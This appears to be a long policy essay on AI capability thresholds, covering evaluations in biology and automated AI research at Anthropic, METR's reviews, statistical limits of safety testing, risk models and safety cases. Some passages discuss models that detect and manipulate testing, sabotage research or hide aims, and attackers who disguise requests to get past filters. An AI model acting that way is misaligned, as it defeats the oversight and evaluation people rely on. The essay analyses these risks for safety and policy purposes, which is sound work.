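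People who doubt the remedy should reconsider if the lag between open models and the best closed ones grows from months to years, because a restriction would then provide much more time. They should also reconsider if attackers keep gaining more from AI than defenders do, even after governments have invested in defence.

Thierer's test of a concrete, near-term threat is easier to meet for hacking than it was in 2024, since an AI model has now broken into another company's systems. He could still argue that a targeted law against such breaches would be enough. The White House accord will test the case for self-policing. Basu reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as a sign that the companies were accepting responsibility, while Amodei called it only "a start". The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, so the administration can still change its mind if the companies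 that signed keep having serious accidents.

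## Whether tests can tell when a threshold has been crossed

All four views depend on somebody finding out what a model can do. A developer with an if-then commitment has to notice when the condition has been met, and a regulator has to know which models need a safety case. Even Thierer, who wants governments to act only on concrete, near-term threats, needs someone to identify those threats. Developers and regulators usually rely on evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Evaluations work well when a model is far below a threshold, but they have worked much less well near one, both for biological weapons and for automated AI research.

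### From a test score to a finding

A developer needs an argument to get from a test score to a conclusion about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under version 2.1 of its policy, Anthropic first had to map the most likely ways an ability could lead to harm. It then had to test the model on tasks that those routes depend on, try about as hard as a realistic attacker would to get good results, and estimate how much the model might improve before the next tests. If Anthropic could not show that the model was far enough below the threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it.

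Testing can go wrong at every step. Weak elicitation, which means not trying hard enough to get a model's best performance, makes the model look less capable than it is. Suppose a model solves a laboratory problem on 5 per cent of attempts. A tester who tries once will probably record a failure. A user who tries 20 times has a 64 per cent chance of getting at least one correct answer, if the attempts are independent, though the user still has to recognise it. The first version of Anthropic's policy set aside 1 per cent of computing power for elicitation. Anthropic later replaced this with a general duty to match the effort it expects from adversaries, because specific methods went out of date.

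Proxy tasks, the exams and exercises that stand in for weapons work, often cause the opposite error. A virology exam leaves out contaminated samples, unsteady hands and weeks of failed attempts, so a high score tends to overstate the practical danger.

A test is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right. It can then show that a model has at least a certain level of ability, but not how far above that level the model is or whether the next model is better. The forum user wunan noted that Anthropic itself described all its tests of AI research ability as close to saturated. Harder tests take months to write, and models may saturate them soon afterward.

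Some models can recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. METR raised this concern in March 2026, in its review of Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic will not guarantee that it can keep the risk of sabotage low, because AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". It also expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and wants developers to consider whether those systems have tampered with the evidence.

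Even an accurate test result can go out of date, because someone may later give the model better tools, fine-tune it or find a better way to prompt it. Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a new assessment once six months of such improvements had accumulated. Anthropic counted them in calendar time because it had no way to measure how much they added to the model's capabilities.

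### Biology and the grey zone

Karnofsky describes a grey zone in which a developer can show neither that a model's risk is low nor that it is high. By February 2026, Anthropic's models had entered this zone in biology and were passing most of the company's quick tests.

A test can become less informative as models improve. To use invented figures, suppose experts think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model could seriously help a novice make a weapon. Nearly all models with that ability (95 per cent) would pass the quick tests, but so would 70 per cent of models without it. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous drops from 20 to 4 per cent. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 25 per cent. The tests can therefore clear a weak model, but experts learn little when a strong one passes.

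When tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, the developer has to fall back on the burden of proof. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4, and it was practical because the company's ASL-3 safeguards were nearly ready. A developer has a much stronger reason to want evidence that the danger is real when the next tier of protection might take years to build.

### A trial with 153 novices

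Scientists can get better evidence by watching people do the laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) report what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of this kind. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks in a real laboratory that together modelled reverse genetics, in which scientists produce a virus from a copy of its genetic material. One randomly chosen group could use AI models, while the other could use the internet but not AI models. Independent judges decided who had succeeded, and the researchers registered their analysis plan before they knew who was in which group.

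The trial's main outcome was whether people completed the core workflow. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce a difference of that size.

The results for separate tasks were slightly more favourable to AI, with the AI group succeeding more often on four of the five. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 69 per cent of the AI group succeeded and 55 per cent of the internet group did, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also combined the tasks in a model that they had not planned beforehand. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They put the probability that AI helped people get further through the steps of each task at between 81 and 96 per cent, depending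 on the task.

That interval is consistent with AI moderately reducing success, having no effect or more than doubling it. The trial was also too small to settle the main outcome. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the completion rate, from 6.6 to 13.2 per cent, researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group, roughly four times as many as they had. Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded, so the true completion rate with AI could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 13 per cent. Karnofsky's suggested tripwire was a 10 per cent chance that a novice succeeds. The trial could not rule out a rate that high for this workflow, although completing it is still well short of making and releasing a weapon.

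The result is nonetheless evidence against the most alarming interpretation of the exam results. In mid-2025, AI models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, but novices who used them in a laboratory usually failed. The novices may have asked the wrong questions or been unable to tell good advice from bad, and neither problem would appear in an exam that the model takes by itself.

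It is much harder to say what the trial implies about the models of December 2026, which are far more capable, can work for longer without help, and have users with more practice. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after the last laboratory session. A new trial would face the same delay, so a result published today would describe models that most users had already replaced. A single trial that found no benefit could not show whether the models were not yet good enough or whether something other than a lack of advice, such as a lack of manual skill, was holding novices back. If repeated trials found no benefit while models improved greatly, that would suggest the second explanation.

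Larger and more frequent trials would help, since the workflow doesn't have to change with every model. A developer could also have a small group start work with each new model before release and expand the group if it did unexpectedly well. Neither approach would produce results quickly enough to be the only basis for deciding whether a model should go on sale next month.

### A threshold for automated research

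Biology tests at least concern a fixed task, but Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns the speed of progress, so the company has to compare actual progress with what would have happened without AI. Anthropic has changed its definition of the threshold several times.

| Version | What crosses the threshold |
|---|---|
| 2.1 (March 2025) | At the lower of two thresholds, full automation of the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher; at the upper, a dramatic acceleration in "effective scaling" |
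| 3.0 (February 2026) | A model that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or progress at double the rate expected without significant AI help |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | The same replacement test, or progress at double both the expected rate without significant AI help and the fastest extended rate observed without it |

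Version 2.1 also had an earlier checkpoint, based on a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic considered it enough to show that a model could not do this range of tasks. This was comparatively easy to test, but once models could do these tasks, the checkpoint no longer gave any assurance that they were below the higher thresholds.

In version 3.0, Anthropic switched to asking whether a model could compress two years of progress into one. Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of AI progress or researchers' productivity. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that it meant the rate of AI progress.

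Under version 3.4, models cross the threshold if they could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research and engineering staff at no more than about five times the cost. A "dramatic acceleration" also meets the threshold. For this, Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the rate of both baselines in the table, and the historical baseline must cover at least three generations of models. Automated research or engineering must be a plausible cause of much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff, more computing power or a general rise in productivity. It must also seem likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

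Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. In the company's example, a developer normally triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain. These gains multiply, so a year at double the normal rate would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

Suppose AI doubles the speed at which researchers improve algorithms but computing power grows as before. Algorithms become 9 times as efficient in a year instead of 3 times, so the total gain is 3 × 9, or 27, which is only a year and a half of normal progress. To reach 81, or two years of normal progress, without faster growth in computing power, researchers would have to make algorithms 27 times as efficient, fitting three ordinary years of improvements into one.

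The July revision also excluded a case that could have counted as a doubling under version 3.1. Suppose the growth of computing power slows, so that progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but help from AI keeps it at the old rate. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count because there could be good reason to expect a steady trend to stay steady.

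The revision also requires that the trend seem likely to lead to greater acceleration, whereas Anthropic's version 3.1 required only that it "could". Both changes make the threshold harder to cross. They fit its purpose of capturing the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, but Anthropic made them while its models were approaching the threshold. Anthropic conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

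### Why surveys and code counts are not enough

Asking Anthropic's researchers how much AI speeds them up would be an unreliable test, because people are bad at judging this. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI tools had made them about 20 per cent faster, when the tools had made them about 19 per cent slower. AI has improved greatly since then, and its real effect on speed has probably improved too. But in METR's 2026 survey, the median reported gain was threefold for speed and only 1.4- to twofold for the value of respondents' work.

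Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, users of the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR regarded these informal polls as very weak evidence. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that even a fourfold gain, taken literally, would mean that AI helped the company as much as letting each technical employee fit four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, into every hour. The post considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were that useful.

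Counting code also has problems. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that such an increase would mean coding agents alone make a researcher more than twice as productive. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Even if he is right, doubling a researcher's output does not necessarily double the rate of progress, as the calculation with algorithms and computing power shows.

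METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* makes a related complaint, that the February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR found the survey evidence inadequate and wanted more leading indicators, meaning measures that change before finished models do.

### What the evidence showed in 2026

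By August, Anthropic was using such indicators, and it wrote in its Risk Report that month that they pointed to acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the speed-up in 2025, but thought AI had become a key reason the faster trends continued. SiliconANGLE reported that the company did not think it had met the threshold but was less confident of this than before.

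METR then reviewed the relevant section with access to the unredacted version and published its findings on 5 November. It thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner writes that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures. "Less than a factor of 2" was therefore true, but readers could not have guessed how close to 2 the figure was. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, a week after version 3.4 took effect, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

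METR published a second, broader study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed employees. Most of those who worked on the study concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

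The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks on one scale. METR estimated that the company's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. This interval is wider than it looks because gains compound. If the index tracked the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, the low end would mean a 27-fold gain in a single year and the high end a gain of about 470-fold.

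Anthropic gave a figure of about 1.7 in its system card for Haiku 5.5. METR's estimate was higher, partly because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at the public models could have attributed the change to a single jump with Mythos. Outsiders who wait for releases therefore learn of an acceleration later than the company's staff, and may mistake it for a one-time jump.

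METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started it but could not account for how long it had lasted. METR's best guess was that about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October came from Anthropic's use of AI, mostly as an assistant to human researchers, though it stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

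On a strict reading of version 3.4, even these estimates fall short of the threshold. If progress is exactly twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, progress without AI would still have been 1.2 times as fast as before. The actual rate is then only about 1.7 times the rate without AI (2 ÷ 1.2), and the policy requires it to be double. With the same 80 per cent share, the overall rate would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one, which is within METR's interval but near the top. The policy also requires a comparison with the fastest extended period, but METR warned that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later rate look better by comparison.

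But METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further. It also found no major bottleneck that would prevent more progress over the next 12 months, though it changed its mind about this several times during the study and was not confident. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, thought that Anthropic already appeared to have crossed the threshold. People with the same evidence can disagree about whether it has because they choose different baselines, divide the credit differently between AI and other causes, and give different weight to trends that have only just begun.

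The index might also be the wrong measure. It favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress on those could be faster than progress on the vaguer parts of research. METR notes that the index has also sometimes understated real-world effects.

### What the public could not see

Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, but it acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than ideal. Much of the redacted evidence was also ambiguous, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

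Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. But he said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster".

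This is a reasonable concern, since a description of how to speed up AI research could worsen the risk that METR was investigating. But it doesn't give the public a reason to trust a conclusion that only one outside group has checked, so more qualified people should see the evidence under secrecy rules. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Its finding is also more credible than a favourable one would have been, because it was unwelcome to a company whose chief executive had just called for a slowdown. It would be more credible still if a second group had independently reached it from the same data.

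### A threshold met on expectations

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares during the same weeks, so it also had to describe its risks to investors. In its first filing, on 26 October, it warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. Zinner compared the documents and found that on 2 November the company added that this had happened before. In that version, Anthropic also warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for faster research.

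On 10 November, Anthropic reported that it had determined the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The company deleted an earlier line saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold. It did not identify the future models, state how much acceleration it expected from them or give a date. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

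In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published a day earlier, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two statements are compatible, because Anthropic was assessing one model in the card and the pace of its research as a whole in the filing. The model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers, but the policy allows Anthropic to count an expected doubling in pace as well as an observed one. A company might expect its next few models to arrive twice as fast even if no single model causes this by itself.

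The distinction could matter because Anthropic attaches several promises to "highly capable" models, which it defines as models that cross this threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold but none of its current models has, it is unclear whether the policy's promise of outside review for heavily redacted Risk Reports covers reports on those models. The promise to delay when Anthropic is ahead is broader, since it also covers highly capable models that the company is about to develop. Anthropic could remove the doubt by stating which duties begin when it meets the threshold on expectations alone.

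Using expectations was still sensible. Anthropic told investors that much of its evidence came from lagging indicators, which change only after the thing they measure has changed. By the time a benchmark shows that progress has sped up, researchers have already done the work that made the models better, and they may be using those models to build the next ones. But a forecast is harder to check than a test result. METR says it was not allowed to describe forecasts for future models, so the public cannot examine the kind of evidence behind the finding.

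### Margins that shrink as progress speeds up

A developer can allow for late measurements by acting well before the threshold, but a margin measured in capability gives less time when progress is faster. If models improve ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's example, and are tested every six months, they gain a factor of 3 between tests, and the sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy would be ample. At double that rate, they gain a factor of 9, and a model could score below the buffer on one test and cross the threshold before the next. The company would have to test at least every five months to stay within the same margin, and more often to have any time to respond. It currently schedules Risk Reports every three to six months, with extra analyses when it finds that a new model is significantly more capable or significantly riskier.

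An earlier trigger would help more than a more precise one. Anthropic has suggested that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come sooner or are easier to measure, with less demanding safeguards. For example, a developer could tighten monitoring of its internal models once the index had risen 1.5 times as fast as usual over two generations. This would sometimes be a false alarm, but tightening monitoring unnecessarily is much less disruptive than halting work unnecessarily, so the developer would have less reason to dispute the measurement.

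How doubt is treated is just as important. Under version 2.1, doubt about whether a threshold had been crossed counted as a crossing. Under version 3.4, the threshold for automated research is met only "if we determine" that it is. The company therefore remained below the threshold in August despite the uncertainty, even though METR thought a crossing was plausible. The older rule would probably have put it above. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra that month, applying its highest tier on the basis of doubt alone.

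Anthropic's own leaders decide whether the threshold has been crossed. They see the internal data first, which is an advantage when progress is fast, and in this case the company reported meeting the threshold before this was evident in its released models. But the company also wrote the definition, revised it in July, chose which evidence outsiders could publish, and decided when its expectations were firm enough to count. An outside evaluator with continuous access, of the kind Anthropic agreed to in September, could at least record the forecasts before anyone knew whether they were right.

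## Whether a developer can show that risk is below a threshold

Once a model crosses a capability threshold, affirmative safety would require its developer to show that the remaining risk is below a stated limit, such as the 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggest for biological weapons. Testing, the obvious method, can support only much weaker claims.

### What a clean test result proves

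Suppose a filter misses a fraction p of dangerous requests, and a tester sends it n such requests, chosen independently. The chance that the filter stops them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. If it stops them all, the tester can rule out any p that would have made this result less than 5 per cent likely. The boundary is where (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the boundary is at p ≈ 3/n.

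If a tester runs n trials without a failure, they can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. A claim of 1 in 1,000 therefore requires 3,000 clean trials, and a claim of 1 in 100,000 requires 300,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, which is roughly 1 in 63,000 for 300,000 trials.

A computer can send a filter 300,000 requests fairly quickly, but the 3/n formula assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. If the tester rewords 100 questions 3,000 times each, the results may provide little more evidence than 100 trials. The formula also assumes that the tester detects every failure. If an automated grader detects only half of the harmful answers, the bound doubles to 6/n.

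Trials with people are far smaller. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 77 novices had access to AI models. Even if none had completed the work, the upper bound on their success rate would have been about 4 per cent.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago, when aircraft makers began to rely on computers for functions whose failure could destroy the aircraft. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) explained that if an observer knows only that a program has run for a certain time without failing, the chance that it will run for the same length of time again without failing is only 50:50. To have even that much confidence that the program will run for a billion hours without failing, the observer would have to watch it do so for a billion hours first.

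Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if it provides most of the confidence in the result. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an engineer who needs a program with a median time to failure of a million hours and can test it for only 1,000. The engineer can conclude that the program meets this requirement only by more or less believing it before the test.

Finding and fixing faults also brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini cite a military-style command and control system whose developers fixed each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, while the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A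 repair can also introduce a new fault, and so can retraining a model.

A developer might point to its record instead. If a method has succeeded in all of n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed again at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten safe models out of ten, the chance that the next one is unsafe would be 1 in 12. This is too pessimistic if the developer has other good evidence, but the record alone cannot show that the risk is anywhere near as low as 1 in 100,000.

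Almost twenty years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found their basic message still valid. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so engineers had more reason to worry about whether they could trust the test equipment and the judge of the results. Littlewood and Strigini also denied reports that they had set a fixed limit on what anyone could prove. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence its makers can collect.

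### Attackers search for the failures

The 3/n bound applies to requests drawn at random, and attackers do not choose their requests at random. Suppose that one phrasing in a million gets past a filter. A tester who sends 300,000 random phrasings has about a 74 per cent chance of finding none that do. An attacker who finds one can reuse it and publish it, and the filter will then fail close to 100 per cent of the time against anyone who copies it.

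Measuring how much skilled effort an attacker needs is more useful than testing with random prompts, which provides no evidence about opponents who search for weaknesses. Anthropic did something like this when it compared its automated red-teaming system with its bug bounty hunters. Both used the same eight questions to attack three generations of its biological weapons classifiers. The comparison provides some evidence about opponents who search, but it does not give the probability of a successful attack, and a well-funded state may be better at finding weaknesses than either the system or the bounty hunters.

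Attackers can also make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, as Anthropic explained when it described the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5. Anthropic had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. A developer can more easily defend a filter that blocks a whole subject, because it doesn't depend on working out why someone is asking. But such a filter also denies legitimate biologists most of the model's help.

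### From attackers to deaths

Even if a developer could measure a filter's performance perfectly, it would have only one of the numbers it needs to estimate risk. For misuse, analysts usually multiply several factors: how many people try, how often each of them tries, how much the model raises their chance of success, what share of attempts get past the safeguards, and how much harm each success causes.

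| Factor | Low-risk end | High-risk end |
|---|---|---|
| People who would try to use the model for an attack | 10 | 1,000 |
| Attempts per person per year | 0.5 | 2 |
| Chance of success that the model adds to each attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Share of attempts that safeguards stop | 99% | 90% |
| Deaths per successful attack | 1,000 | 1 million |

Multiplying the figures at the low-risk end gives 0.0005 expected deaths a year, and multiplying those at the high-risk end gives 200,000. All five factors are very unlikely to lie at the same end, so analysts use Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times.

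Suppose each range has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true value, the factors are independent, and the uncertainty is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale. The median result is about 10 deaths a year, and 90 per cent of the results fall between 0.07 and 1,400. The average is about 900, because a small number of very high results dominate it. A developer could truthfully quote either 10 or 900 from the same simulation.

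Without the last row, the simulation gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 110,000 to 1 in 90 that the model causes a successful attack. If the legal limit were 1 in 10,000, someone who accepted every range in the table would be only about 30 per cent confident that the model met it.

The developer can study its own safeguards more closely than any other factor, but this would do little to narrow the estimated risk. If it learned exactly what share of attempts the safeguards stop, the ratio between the highest and lowest estimates of successful attacks would fall from 1,100 to about 800. Most of the uncertainty comes from how many people would attempt an attack and how much the model would help them.

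The factors may also be related. An AI model that is more helpful to attackers might lead more people to become attackers. If those two factors were perfectly correlated, the top of the range would be about 15,000 times the bottom. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop of 22 experts, found that most current risk models are built on the assumption that factors are independent, and that this is rarely justified. A risk model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be related, and someone would have to estimate each relationship.

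### Asking experts for the numbers

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, has made the most detailed attempt to fill in such a chain with real estimates. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) start with a scenario that combines a type of attacker, a target and a method. They break the attack into steps and use past incidents to estimate the risk without AI. They then ask experts how each number would change if attackers had a model that could solve a particular benchmark task but usually failed at anything harder. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty lets them later convert a new model's benchmark score into a risk estimate.

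Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from amateur phishing to espionage by leading states. For one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, they invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate the numbers, and nine took part. Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between them. The experts discussed their reasons in a workshop and then estimated again, a method called a Delphi study. The scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert.

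For the other scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5, prompted to answer as five different kinds of security expert. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 raised the expected yearly damage. The largest proportional increase was in amateur phishing. The estimated damage was even higher for a future model that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

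The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk that the human experts expected could be more than ten times as large as the simulated one. In the two scenarios where AI appeared to lower the risk, the reduction may also be partly an artefact, because the simulated experts tended to give narrower ranges than those used for the risk without AI.

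Some estimates were also odd. One expert's figure for attacks with AI was a third of their figure without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but hope that publishing them will show experts exactly where they disagree. They have some evidence that this works. When they secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, he objected to all three. This was only one reviewer, but a false verbal rating such as "significant" would have been harder for him to catch.

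Cybersecurity experts can draw on decades of breach reports and lists of software flaws. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that biologists have no comparable database, so they have to reason about attacks that have never happened.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimated the risk from one biological scenario, in which a lone attacker or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He estimated how many people have various levels of training, what share could make a virus, how many would get past the authorities, how many would want to try, how often the virus would spread, and how many people it would kill. He combined case studies of past terrorists, interviews, a forecasting survey and comparisons with other rare events.

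He then supposed that future AI systems crossed two thresholds: they enabled an extra 10 per cent of people with a science or engineering degree to make a virus as complex as influenza, and they helped attackers produce plans that an expert panel judged satisfactory. The 2025 laboratory trial found nothing like the first effect, although it was small and tested weaker models than today's.

| Lone-attacker epidemics, without added safeguards | Righetti's estimate (90% range) | Median of 11 reviewers (90% range) |
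|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance without this AI help | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Yearly chance with it | 1.0% (0.15–13%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year with it | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The reviewers were six specialists and five superforecasters, who have exceptional records of predicting events. Their agreement with Righetti is mildly reassuring, but they were reviewing his analysis rather than starting from scratch. The top of his range for deaths is about 250 times the bottom, and the reviewers' range is even wider.

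### How to build a safety case

A risk model estimates how much harm to expect, and a safety case is an argument that the harm is acceptable. To build a safety case, a developer first defines the system, how people will use it and what outcome would be unacceptable. The main claim might be that offering a model to the public for a year will not significantly raise the chance of a biological attack. The developer then divides this claim into smaller ones about each way the attack could happen, and supports each with evidence and an explanation of why the evidence is enough. Jackson and colleagues see the two methods as complementary because a risk model's estimates can serve as evidence in a safety case.

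High confidence in the main claim requires even higher confidence in each claim that supports it. If a case depends on ten independent claims and the developer is 99 per cent sure of each, the developer can be only about 90 per cent sure that all ten are true. To be 99.9 per cent sure overall, it would need to be 99.99 per cent sure of each.

The simplest argument is that the model cannot do serious harm. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates how thin the evidence for this can be. The developer of Beam gave a small number of novices five hours to plan how to reconstruct the 1918 influenza virus in a laboratory, with help from either Beam or a rival model, Kimi K3. An expert scored the plans. The sample was small and included a significant outlier. The developer concluded from this that neither model offers novices material help, but results this noisy support very little. Comparing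 two models also cannot show how much either helps novices beyond what they could do alone, unless a third group works without a model or the plans are plainly useless. The developer did treat the trial as only one piece of evidence.

Inability arguments in biology often depend on tacit knowledge, the practical skill people learn at the bench rather than from instructions. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may give false security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make a bomb. His success shows that a determined amateur can sometimes acquire such skills, though working with a living virus may be harder. The novices in the 2025 trial mostly failed even with AI, which supports the older view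 that tacit knowledge is a barrier, at least for people less determined than he was.

When a model is clearly capable, the developer can argue that its safeguards will prevent the harm. Anthropic relied on its ASL-3 classifiers, rapid patching, rewards for reporting jailbreaks, and contractors who watched forums and black markets for stolen credentials. A safety case also has to cover the vetting of users exempt from the classifiers' restrictions, because a terrorist who passed the vetting would not need to defeat the classifiers.

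The case must also show that the safeguards are switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on 133 million exchanges with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are probably less dangerous than anonymous customers, but a high test score would not have revealed this gap. If a filter misses 1 dangerous request in 1,000 when it is running, and it is off for 1 per cent of traffic, it will miss about 1.1 per cent of dangerous requests overall, eleven times the rate measured in tests.

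The third kind of argument concerns a model's dispositions, meaning what it tends to do when it could do otherwise. A developer might argue that its model would not sabotage research even if nobody were watching. The developer could cite evidence from the model's behaviour and internal workings, as well as experiments in which researchers deliberately train a model to have hidden aims and then try to detect them. This argument addresses loss of control but does little to address misuse, since a model may help a terrorist because it is obedient. It is also the hardest to support by testing, because a model with hidden aims has a reason to behave well in tests.

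### Barriers that fail together

The safeguards around a model can share a weakness, as a nuclear plant's backup generators can. If two safeguards each fail on 1 per cent of requests and their failures are independent, both fail on 1 request in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). If they always fail on the same requests, both fail on 1 request in 100, and the second safeguard adds nothing.

Two barriers can fail together even if different teams build them separately. Littlewood and Strigini explain this with programs written by separate teams to do the same job. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails, the input was probably a hard one, and the other program is more likely to fail as well. In experiments, using several versions improved reliability, but by much less than it would have if the versions had failed independently.

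Suppose that 5 per cent of dangerous requests to an AI model are disguised. A filter misses a fifth of the disguised requests and none of the others, so it misses 1 per cent overall. The model's training to refuse misses the same shares. Multiplying the two overall rates suggests that 1 dangerous request in 10,000 gets past both barriers. But even if chance alone decides which disguised requests each barrier misses, both miss 1 disguised request in 25, which is 1 in 500 of all dangerous requests, or twenty times as many. An attacker who has learned to disguise every request would get past both barriers about once in every 25 attempts.

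A developer can avoid some of this guesswork by attacking the whole system at once instead of multiplying the scores of its parts. By the 3/n rule, the developer would need 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claim that the joint failure rate is at most 1 in 10,000. Automated requests make that many trials feasible, but the result would apply only to the kinds of attack the tester tried.

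### Anthropic's case that its models will not cause a catastrophe

Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report contains one of the fullest public arguments from dispositions. It addresses the danger from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, in Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2. Anthropic sorts misalignment by whether it is known or unknown, and by whether it affects everything a model does or appears only in certain contexts. For each kind, Anthropic argues either that it is unlikely or that other protections would probably contain it.

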